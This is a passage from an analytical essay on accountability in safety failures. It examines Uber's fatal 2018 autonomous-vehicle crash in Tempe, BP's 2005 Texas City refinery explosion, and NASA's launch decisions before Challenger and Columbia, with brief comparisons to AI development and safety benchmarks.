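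Each of these decisions had a plausible explanation, but together they left little to protect a pedestrian whom the software had misclassified if Vasquez looked away. Similarly, OpenAI's teams had separately tested changes that caused trouble when combined.

### Reports of pressure for smooth rides and more miles

The press reported commercial reasons for some of these choices, but the NTSB did not confirm those reasons. Streetsblog USA (2018) collected two reports. One, citing anonymous sources, said Uber had tuned its emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. The other said the company was rushing to offer rides to paying passengers in Arizona by the end of the year.

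Business Insider reported, citing employees and documents, that the unit had turned off emergency braking partly to impress Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for around April. It also reported that its sources blamed disorder inside the unit, and that emails it had reviewed showed engineers had altered the car's ability to swerve. When an employee later asked whether there was any truth in the investigation, Business Insider reported, Khosrowshahi and the head of the unit spent several minutes addressing the question.

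One of Uber's internal measures was the distance its cars travelled between "bad experiences", such as braking too hard or startling passengers. CityLab (2018), citing BuzzFeed, reported that in a week of March 2017, cars on one Tempe loop averaged two miles between bad experiences and 0.67 miles before a human had to intervene. A year later, Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, according to a New York Times report relayed by 12News. Waymo, a competitor, said its cars had averaged about 5,600 miles per intervention in California, though roads and counting methods differ.

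A team judged on "bad experiences" gets credit for preventing needless stops but is not penalized when its car fails to brake for a hazard and the operator takes over smoothly. Counting interventions has a similar weakness. The NTSB cites researchers Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk's criticism of California's rule that companies must report how often their systems disengage. A company can improve its figures by letting its car keep driving in situations where a more cautious one would hand over control.

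The desire for a smooth ride and the fear of false alarms are compatible explanations, since needless braking is both uncomfortable and dangerous. Two details count against the simplest commercial explanation, that Uber endangered pedestrians to please its passengers. Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, four months before the crash. Its most direct statement about comfort may also have been misunderstood. Uber told the NTSB early on that it disabled emergency braking to reduce "erratic" behaviour. Fortune (2018) took this as the reason for switching off Volvo's system, but the NTSB's final report attributes that decision to the radars and brakes.

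### What the board found and what the courts did

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The state had not required Uber to apply for permission to test or explain how it would manage the risks.

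In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green criticises the NTSB for treating Uber's part as secondary. He argues that completing the same uneventful route 72 times inevitably dulled the operator's vigilance. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote separately that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He criticised both Vasquez for watching her phone and Uber for deciding that it no longer needed a second person.

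Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the attorney for neighbouring Yavapai County, concluded that there was no basis for charging Uber as a company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

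This outcome is consistent with the board's findings because the board and the prosecutors had different jobs. The NTSB looks for ways to prevent future crashes and does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a particular crime. It is easier to prove that one person looked away than that a company's decisions about staffing, software and supervision together amounted to an offence. As a result, the only person convicted had no say in those decisions.

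### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had limited control over it, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice disrupted the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane whose condition they did not understand. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes more than on how automation had shaped them.

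Uber made Vasquez the main safeguard against anything its software missed, but the software sounded no alarm until 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB calls people "very poor" at monitoring automation, and research it cites shows that they get worse at spotting failures as failures become rarer. The supervisor's job therefore gets harder as the car improves. A company that relies on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving should expect that person's attention to lapse sometimes.

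There is still a strong case for holding her responsible. Her account was streaming a television programme for the whole trip. She looked down towards the centre of the car for 34% of the time it was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds and for five of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber had trained her not to use a phone, and posters beside the drivers' lounge repeated the rule. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. According to the Associated Press, her lawyers later said that she was only listening to the programme and was looking at work messages on another phone. She had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its records showed no activity.

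The idea of a moral crumple zone therefore fits the division of blame in Tempe better than it fits Vasquez's own conduct. Elish is concerned with people who had little control, whereas Vasquez could have braked. Even a just culture, the policy of protecting honest errors discussed in a later section, allows recklessness to be punished. However, her fault does not reduce Uber's. Uber's managers had days or months to consider decisions that affected every operator and every pedestrian on the test routes. Their arrangement would have been dangerous even with a more careful operator, because pedestrians' safety would still have depended on one person's attention.

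### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It commissioned internal and external reviews and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

Uber's engineers changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. They removed action suppression and let the car brake to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Uber reported that false alarms had not increased, but this was at 25 mph, when the car has more time to check a hazard, so it doesn't prove that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before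 the original impact and stopped the car in time. This was a much easier test than a new hazard would be, because the engineers knew what had gone wrong.

The organisational changes addressed a wider range of failures. Uber created a safety department under an experienced manager and made it independent of the development and testing teams. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop. Uber also began building a safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks, and expected the work to take four or five years.

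Some insiders were unconvinced. Business Insider interviewed ten current and former employees, who described a paranoid culture in which people thought promotions were political. A leaked survey showed that staff felt good about the safety of their cars but were stressed. Uber gave up the unit before completing the changes. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, another developer acquired it, and the board closed its recommendation about the safety management system in April 2024.

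### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals directly with the division of blame. It allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for ensuring that it continues to meet that standard.

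The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who generally cannot be guilty of an offence arising from how the vehicle drives while the self-driving feature is on. If an authorised car hit a pedestrian because its software had misclassified her as a bicycle, prosecutors could not charge the user with careless driving for failing to notice her. The user must still take over when the car gives a proper warning, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

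If the car drives badly, the authorised company can face fines, orders to correct the fault or loss of its authorisation. Withholding or falsifying safety information is a crime, with heavier penalties when it leads to death or serious injury. The company must also nominate an individual to be responsible for the information it supplies, like the accountable executives in aviation described later. The Act provides for inspectors who, like the NTSB, investigate incidents without assigning blame.

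The Act would not have protected someone in Vasquez's position. Uber's car needed constant supervision, so it would have failed the test for authorisation. A safety driver in a prototype on British roads is still legally the driver. The Act makes companies responsible for finished products, but the Tempe crash happened during development, when software is least reliable. The Act does prevent a company from selling a car as self-driving while relying on its owner to catch the software's mistakes.

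Much of the scheme was not yet in force in 2026. The Department for Transport announced in June 2025 that it would allow small pilots of self-driving taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. How strict the scheme is will depend on the detailed safety principles. The Act requires these to aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, but leaves regulators to decide how to measure that safety.

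### Who answers for the crash

Uber's engineers and managers set the limits on braking, switched off Volvo's system and removed the second operator. The NTSB does not name the individuals who approved these choices.

Uber's training programme and disciplinary records show the company knew that its software could raise false alarms, that its operators met pedestrians in the middle of the road, and that some operators used their phones. Unlike the maker of the hospital score, Uber did not need outsiders to discover the danger, but it had nobody whose main job was to put these facts together.

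Uber's leaders could have stopped the tests at any time. Arizona's governor could have too, and he suspended them eight days after the crash. Vasquez could have stopped the car on the night of the crash. The procedure that allowed any employee to request a halt to testing came only after the crash.

Herzberg died, and Vasquez has a criminal record. Uber paid a settlement and closed its Tempe operation, so the other operators there lost their jobs. Eric Meyhofer still headed the unit when Business Insider interviewed his staff about the new safety rules.

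## BP's Texas City refinery: judging safety by the wrong measure

Unlike Uber's self-driving unit, which had no safety manager or formal safety plan, BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, had a safety department, regular audits and a safety measure that counted towards bonuses. That measure was improving when, on 23 March 2005, an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people and injured 180.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, spent two years on the case. Its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), traces the explosion to decisions by executives in London as well as to faulty equipment. BP also funded an outside review of its five US refineries by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its leader, former US secretary of state James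 Baker.

### How the tower overflowed

After a maintenance shutdown, operators were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without drawing any off, contrary to the written procedure. At 1.04pm the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet, and the alarms failed to alert the operators.

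The overflow ran down a pipe, opened three relief valves and filled a drum whose tall stack was open to the air. The drum dated from the 1950s, and the refinery's owners had never connected it to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum. According to ISHN's *Chemical Safety Board findings vs. OSHA's emphasis on the numbers*, contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating an excellent injury record.

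Overfilling the tower was common. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge in more than three-quarters of startups. Operators did not report this, and managers did not review the computer records that showed it.

### Why the injury rate missed the danger

Refineries distinguish personal safety, which covers falls, vehicle accidents and other mishaps that usually hurt one worker, from process safety, which covers leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many. BP judged both mainly by injury rates, especially the yearly number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers.

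This rate excludes deaths. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that their rate was the "best ever". That March a pipe had ruptured and caused a $30 million fire, and in May a contractor had died in a fall. In September hot water and steam fatally burned two more workers.

A hypothetical refinery shows how the injury rate can improve while the plant becomes more dangerous. It has 2,000 workers and 20 recordable injuries a year, a rate of 1.0 per 100 workers. Its managers enforce rules about handrails, gloves and seat belts, and injuries fall to 10 a year, a rate of 0.5. Meanwhile, they postpone repairs to gauges and alarms, which raises the chance of a major explosion from 1% a year to 5%. Broken alarms don't add to the injury count until there is an explosion, and in any given year there is still a 95% chance that there won't be one.

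A long period without an explosion is not much more reassuring. If the risk of an explosion is p every year, the chance of going n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk of an explosion | Chance of none in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

A refinery with a 5% yearly risk of an explosion will probably have a clean record after ten years, and the chance of avoiding an explosion by luck doesn't fall below 5% until year 59. Texas City had nine plant managers in the decade from 1997, and a manager who stays for two years at that risk has a 90% chance of leaving before an explosion. Consultants whom the refinery hired in 2004 reported that, with such turnover, managers found it more acceptable to save money on maintaining equipment because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch".

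The Baker Panel acknowledged that other companies also used injury rates in this way. The federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, so a refinery with a low rate was less likely to be inspected. CBS News reported that OSHA's enforcement director responded to this criticism by saying the agency had gone to great effort to direct its resources "to where we think we need to be".

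### Bonuses and budget cuts

Under the refinery's bonus scheme, cost measures determined 50% of the payout and safety measures 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, so no part of the bonus depended on leaks or overdue inspections. Someone who put off replacing the old drum would improve the cost measures and leave the injury rate unchanged.

Senior managers also had performance contracts, which affected their pay. The contracts gave the most weight to financial results and cost reduction, and also covered plant reliability. Health, safety and environmental measures typically counted for less than 20% of the total. The contracts included deaths as a measure, but not process safety.

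In 1999 BP's chief executive, John Browne, told the company's businesses to cut their cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001. One refinery's leader thought this was unsafe after years of cuts and refused to carry it out in full. Texas City came close to the target, partly by cutting inspection staff, training courses and fire drills. In late 2004, BP's refining executives asked for another 25% cut. The head of Texas City objected and got less than half of the cut reversed, although his refinery made over $1 billion in profit that year, more than any other BP refinery.

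The refinery's maintenance spending rose by 33% between 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. The CSB concluded that cost-cutting had left the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe, while the Baker Panel did not have enough information to decide whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety projects to save costs. These findings are compatible, because repeated cuts can wear out a plant without anyone deciding to risk an explosion.

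Bonuses rose despite the three deaths in 2004. The refinery's leader praised supervisors for safety work that had led BP's London headquarters to raise the site's scores and "improve all of our payouts!"

### How far the warnings travelled

Many people at BP knew that the refinery was in poor condition, and several of their warnings reached senior executives.

| Date | Warning | Who received it | Response |
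|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | A study found more than 80 leaks of flammable material in two years and "serious concerns" about a major accident | Executives in London | A repair programme aimed mostly at docks, tanks and other infrastructure, not the process units |
| October 2002 | A follow-up analysis blamed a decade of maintenance cuts | BP group managers | In the same month, the vice president for refining declared a financial "crisis mode" |
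| March 2004 | An internal audit of 35 BP businesses found poor understanding of major hazards | Head of refining and marketing | An order to focus on following work rules and on vehicle safety |
| September 2004 | Process safety staff classed Texas City as high risk | BP's refining leadership | A new goal for completing overdue safety work, early in 2005 |
| January 2005 | A survey of 1,080 employees found "exceptional" fear of a catastrophe | Site leaders, then two refining vice presidents | Praise for the refinery's efforts to change its culture |
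| March 2005 | The refinery's safety plan predicted that it would probably "kill someone" within 12 to 18 months | Refinery managers | The explosion came eight days later |

What Browne and the board knew is less clear. Each refinery was supposed to report to the chief executive every year, but staff merged its report with others on the way up. The 2004 summary for Browne reported "real advancements" in safety and health and omitted the three major accidents at Texas City. The Baker Panel found that formal reports no longer included figures for individual refineries by the time they reached the head of refining and marketing.

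The injury rate affected at least one decision. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining told the CSB that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates had improved. A better measure might have changed that decision, even if no one had gained a new veto or been braver about reporting problems.

The specialists in process safety, which includes preventing explosions, also had little standing. Amoco, which owned the refinery before merging with BP, had a central process safety group that reported to a senior vice president. BP broke up the group to save money and gave most of its work to individual sites. At Texas City, according to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*, process safety staff reported to a manager who knew little about the subject and was more concerned with personal safety, the only kind of safety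 in his team's incentive scheme. The process safety staff had no reporting line to the site's leader or to BP's corporate head of health and safety.

In *Failure to learn* (2008), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins regards the disaster as a failure to use existing knowledge and compares it with a 1998 explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia. Human Factors 101's *People can forget to be afraid* (2023) explains that Hopkins's title refers to the many warnings from the industry, other BP sites and the refinery itself. One warning came from Grangemouth, BP's refinery in Scotland, which had three serious incidents in 2000. Browne told staff that October that the company would learn from them. In 2004 three BP engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published the lessons. They warned that days lost to injury were a poor guide to process safety and recommended separate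 measures for major hazards.

### Leading and lagging indicators

The engineers wanted two kinds of measures. Lagging indicators count failures that have already occurred, such as leaks. Leading indicators, such as the share of alarms that technicians have tested on time, show whether safeguards are working. The CSB compares relying only on lagging indicators to driving while looking in the rear-view mirror.

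Texas City already collected some of this information. Its leaks rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the share of process safety tasks that staff completed on schedule fell from 95% to 79%, against a target of 90%. The process safety manager said this decline followed BP's 2003 decision to remove the measure from the bonus formula.

The Baker Panel asked BP to adopt both kinds of indicator and to help the industry agree on a common set. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, published Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754), a standard that divides indicators into four tiers, shown here with examples from Texas City.

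| Tier | What a company counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The most serious releases, such as those that kill someone or cause a major fire | The explosion of March 2005 |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | Moderately serious leaks among the 607 in 2004 |
| 3 | Events that put safeguards to the test | Liquid rising above its safe level during a startup |
| 4 | How well people carry out routine safety work | 79% of tasks completed on schedule |

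Companies count Tier 1 and Tier 2 events in a standard way so that the counts can be compared across companies. The lower tiers are mainly for a plant's own use. They should provide more warning because their events are far more common. For example, a tower that overfills at most startups gives managers many chances to notice the problem before an explosion.

Researchers cannot easily establish whether such indicators predict major accidents. Texas City's figures were getting worse before the explosion, but investigators examined them knowing what had happened. A proper test would also need plants with equally bad figures that never exploded. If a hundred refineries each had a 1% yearly risk, researchers could expect only about ten explosions in ten years. The case for the indicators therefore rests largely on an understanding of how accidents happen. It is a good case, because an untested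 alarm is less likely to work, but a manager can't use it to work out how dangerous a completion rate of 79% is.

Better indicators do not guarantee that companies will act on them. ISHN reports that the CSB later concluded that BP, its drilling contractor Transocean, industry associations and offshore regulators had not effectively learned the lessons about indicators by the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) notes that the agency cited Texas City again after a fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio.

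The new measures can also become less reliable once they are used as targets, as Goodhart's law describes. Staff at Texas City had ticked off steps in the startup procedure that they had not completed, and somebody had marked an outdated version of the procedure as current. People may tick off more unfinished tasks if their bonus depends on meeting a schedule, or report fewer leaks if it depends on having few. Staff were already leaving some incidents unreported "in fear of consequences", according to the refinery's 2005 safety plan.

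But the fall in completed tasks after 2003 suggests that work outside the bonus formula gets neglected. One reasonable compromise is to reward routine safety work only when independent inspectors have checked that it was done, and to leave reports of leaks and near misses out of bonus calculations.

Kroll and colleagues make a related criticism of AI developers, who they say treat scores on benchmarks (standard tests) for bias, toxicity or alignment as measures of safety. They argue that good scores are necessary but do not establish that a system is safe, because accidents can arise from how a model interacts with people, organisations and other software even when each part works as specified.

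### Fines, a guilty plea and the managers

OSHA found 301 wilful violations at the refinery after the explosion and fined BP $21 million, the largest penalty it had ever issued. The fine was less than eight days of the refinery's 2004 profit. In 2010, after OSHA concluded that BP had not corrected all the hazards as promised, the company agreed to pay another $50.6 million.

BP's US refining subsidiary also pleaded guilty to a felony under the Clean Air Act. In 2009 a federal judge accepted the plea agreement, which included a $50 million fine and three years' probation, although victims had objected that the agreement was too lenient. The subsidiary was the only defendant, so the case did not decide whether any individual manager had committed a crime.

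The Baker Panel criticised Browne by name, although its terms of reference excluded assigning blame. According to MarketWatch (2007), the panel thought he had shown leadership on environmental issues, and that BP's refineries would probably have performed better if he had done the same on process safety. The CSB, which identifies most managers only by job title, warned that focusing on the mistakes of operators and supervisors would miss the underlying causes. It also called on BP to appoint a board member with process safety expertise.

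BP had been stricter with its workforce. After the accidents of spring 2004, the refinery's leader increased the use of punishment to create what he called a "culture of discipline". Many workers told the consultants that they felt blamed when they were hurt, and that investigations stopped too quickly at operator error.

### Who set the measures and who could have acted

Browne set the 25% cost target in 1999, and refining executives in London approved the bonus payouts. No single person has been publicly identified as choosing the injury rate as the bonus scheme's only safety measure. The trade magazine EHS Today reported that BP's own investigators concluded the company had no adequate early warning system. BP accepted their findings.

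The process safety manager at Texas City had published an article about the limits of injury rates, and several refining executives had been told about the plant's condition. In this respect BP resembled Facebook more than the maker of the hospital risk score, because its own staff had found the problem and explained it to people with the power to act.

The refinery's leader could have shut down unsafe units, though workers said that when they pointed out dangers, they were often told "the unit cannot come down now". Executives in London controlled the money. BP also required managers to sign a form before a unit could start up, confirming, among other things, that everyone who wasn't needed had left the area, but on the day of the startup the managers carried out none of the form's steps.

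The explosion cost BP more than $1.5 billion. The 15 people it killed were contractors, in or near trailers whose position BP had chosen.

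## NASA's launch reviews before Challenger and Columbia

BP's managers took a falling injury rate as a sign that their refinery was safe. Managers at NASA, the US space agency, were similarly reassured when space shuttles returned safely despite damage. The shuttle was a reusable spacecraft launched with two solid-fuel booster rockets and a large external fuel tank. NASA lost Challenger on 28 January 1986 and Columbia on 1 February 2003, and each accident killed all seven people on board. Both times, engineers had warned about the fault while there was still time to investigate it.

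NASA had a formal process for catching such faults. Before each flight, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and managers then passed the certificates up through four levels of flight readiness reviews to headquarters. On paper, this was a far stricter check than OpenAI's review of its April 2025 update.

### The conference of 27 January 1986

Each booster came in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary as backup, sealed each joint between segments against burning gas. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, made the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. The forecast temperature for Challenger's launch was 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol calculated that the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C).

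The Rogers Commission (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986) used testimony to reconstruct the evening before the launch. Thiokol's engineers faxed their charts, some handwritten, to NASA and presented them by telephone from about 8.45pm.

Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. His main evidence was the 53°F flight in January 1985, when gas had blown past the primary rings in two joints and left grease "black just like coal". Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the colder flight was much worse. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't. He said he had been trying since October to get data on how cold affected the rubber.

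The engineers had overlooked stronger evidence. They compared two flights on which gas had leaked, but left out the flights without damage. Seals had shown heat damage on every launch below 61°F, but on only four of the 21 warmer launches.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules, and that NASA might have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

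Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, with photographs and a sketch of the joint, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers made the decision without polling the engineers.

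They reasoned that a ring could erode three times as much as any had so far and still seal, and that the secondary ring would hold if the primary one failed. At about 11pm Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol now recommended launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept objecting in person after the call, and NASA's managers told him it was not his concern.

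The people who gave final approval for the launch knew nothing about this argument.

| Manager | Role | What he knew before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Larry Mulloy | Booster manager at Marshall | Took part in the conference |
| Stanley Reinartz | Head of Marshall's shuttle office and Mulloy's boss | Took part, and chose not to inform Aldrich |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the chain of launch approval | That some people at Thiokol had objected and the matter was settled |
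| Arnold Aldrich | Manager of the whole shuttle programme | Nothing about the objection |
| Jesse Moore | Head of space flight at NASA headquarters | Nothing about the objection |

Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11.30pm to discuss the weather facing the booster recovery ships. They did not mention the seals. Mulloy told the commission that his level of management had resolved the issue, that no launch rule had been broken, and that many problems never went higher. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about the concern over the seals.

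### How the burden of proof moved

In a launch review, the contractor normally has to show that its equipment is ready. That evening the engineers were instead trying to show that it would fail. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified. He said he noticed the change only several days later.

The two standards give different answers only when the evidence is incomplete, as it usually is for conditions that nobody has tried. Mulloy cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, but these used a laboratory device, not a real joint. The coldest test of a complete motor he knew of was at 40°F. His evidence would have been too weak to show that a launch at 26°F was safe, but it was enough to overrule an engineer who had to show that it was unsafe.

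The engineers faced a standard of proof that nobody could have met. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that even on Challenger five of the joints did not fail. If Boisjoly had "proved" that all the joints would fail, he would have been wrong, and the crew would still have died. OpenAI's testers faced the same difficulty.

The same thing happened on the morning of the launch. Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the part of the shuttle that carried the crew), worried that ice on the launch tower might damage the orbiter, and told NASA it could not assure that it was safe to fly. NASA's managers did not take this as an objection, partly because Rockwell had not plainly said no. The commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and concluded that ice did not cause the accident, but criticised NASA for seeming to require proof that launching was unsafe.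 A fixed question, such as "Do you certify that this is safe?", would have removed the ambiguity, because any answer short of yes would have stopped the launch.

### How damage became normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why NASA was flying with damaged seals at all. She called the cause the "normalisation of deviance", the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing bad has yet followed. Kroll and colleagues call her investigation a landmark and present Challenger as a standard example of an organisation that failed to combine what its own people knew.

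The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which drew on Vaughan's advice, describes how NASA came to accept damage to the shuttle's O-rings. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage these seals, so the first damage violated the design. Engineers analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and let the shuttle fly. That decision changed the standard for the next one. When damage recurred, reviewers compared it with the damage they had already accepted and classed it as within their experience. Slightly worse damage then widened the range that counted as experience. Engineers knew what was happening to the seals but never fully understood why.

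Thiokol's claim of a threefold margin had the same weakness. Thiokol measured the margin from the worst erosion on earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. Without knowing what caused the erosion, nobody could be confident that it would stay within three times the previous worst on the next flight. The 24 successful flights were not strong evidence of safety either, just as years without an explosion prove little about a refinery. Even if every launch had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of all 24 succeeding would have been about 38%.

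The paperwork made the O-ring damage less visible. In July 1985, after a primary seal failed, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal restriction on further flights until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. He then waived it for six flights in a row. His superiors did not know about the constraint or the waivers, and no rule ensured that they would. Aldrich testified that the booster office did not class erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system for tracking anomalies. The commission found that NASA had followed the procedure for Challenger's readiness reviews, but the O-ring problem did not come up in them.

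### Misconduct or a shared mistake?

Many journalists took the commission's evidence to show that managers had knowingly overruled their engineers. The commission itself concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". On this reading, the people mainly to blame are a few who put the schedule or a contract ahead of the crew, and a sensible response would be to punish them and protect engineers who speak up.

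Vaughan's account spreads responsibility more widely. Feynman had compared the launches to Russian roulette, but the board replied that someone playing Russian roulette knows death may be imminent. NASA's staff judged each flight on its own and thought each decision correct. If that is right, replacing the managers would achieve little, because their successors would inherit the same files, definitions and experience. The board still wrote that people must always take responsibility for their actions, but it added that resignations alone would not solve NASA's problems.

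Each reading better explains a different part of the story. Normalisation explains the years of flights with damaged seals, and why a warning about those seals surprised Mulloy. It is less convincing as an explanation of the night before the launch. Boisjoly had warned his managers in writing six months earlier that they risked losing a flight, and the engineers' recommendation was explicit. Mason and Lund may have sincerely believed the seals would hold, since Mason denied that NASA's remarks much affected his thinking. But they knew their own specialists disagreed, and Reinartz knew he was keeping a serious dispute from Aldrich. People can share in an organisation's mistake and still be to blame for how they responded to a clear warning.

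### Columbia's foam strike

Foam insulation had been coming off the shuttle's external tank since the earliest flights. This also violated the design, but NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance job because technicians could replace the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles after landing. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers gave the event a lower classification than similar earlier events, and NASA flew the next shuttle without fixing the problem.

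Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and foam struck its left wing less than 82 seconds later. Engineers on a Debris Assessment Team wanted images of the wing in orbit, but programme managers refused. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers had decided the strike was a maintenance matter long before any analysis began. They also believed, without having studied the question, that they could do nothing about serious damage.

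The team therefore had to show that the wing was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The board wrote that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof", 17 years after Thiokol's engineers had faced the same problem. The team relied instead on a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. That limitation appeared at the bottom of a slide whose title suggested that the model was cautious. The team's briefing took 40 minutes, but the managers running the mission heard a three-minute version and never received the emails from other worried engineers.

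The foam had made a hole in the wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air melted the wing's structure from inside, and the orbiter broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land.

After the foam strike, the chair of the mission's management team looked up the reasoning that had justified launching after the October incident and called it "lousy" in an email. The earlier review's approval was therefore weak evidence that foam was harmless, but the team, in meetings she led, still quickly concluded that there was no safety issue.

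### Why the board blamed the organisation

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure "had as much to do with this accident as the External Tank foam". This is a judgement, but the board had good evidence for it. The Rogers Commission had asked for an independent safety office in 1986. NASA created one at headquarters, but it had no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere, who still depended on funding from the programmes they were checking. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, and a 1999 review found that NASA's safety organisation was still not independent enough.

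In practice, the shuttle programme decided how much safety work to pay for. One safety official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and ran a pre-launch review that covered his own work. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% during the 1990s. The official had good reason to avoid conflict with the programme, even if nobody told him not to raise concerns.

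### An independent technical authority

The board's main remedy was an independent technical authority, a body that controls safety requirements and does not answer to the managers of cost and schedule. Headquarters would fund it directly. Among other powers, it would:

- set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body that could waive them
- decide what counts as an anomaly
- analyse trends and hazards across the whole shuttle
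- verify independently that each flight was ready

According to Warwick, board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." If an independent body had set those margins in 1985, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint, and his office could not have kept seal erosion out of the records by declining to call it an anomaly.

The model came largely from the US Navy. Its nuclear propulsion programme separates technical authority from programme management, encourages minority opinions, and appoints its director for at least eight years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. But the Navy differs from NASA in its training, its budgets and the machines it runs, so it is unclear from this record how much the separation of authority contributed.

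NASA set up its technical authority in 2005 under the agency's chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers responsible for particular systems. Michael Griffin, who became head of NASA that April, soon moved it to the directors of NASA's centres and their engineering departments, with parallel lines for safety and for health. Its funding remained separate from the programmes. The change kept the authority close to engineers who understood the hardware, but it also relied on the centres, and managers at one centre had kept the O-ring dispute from Aldrich.

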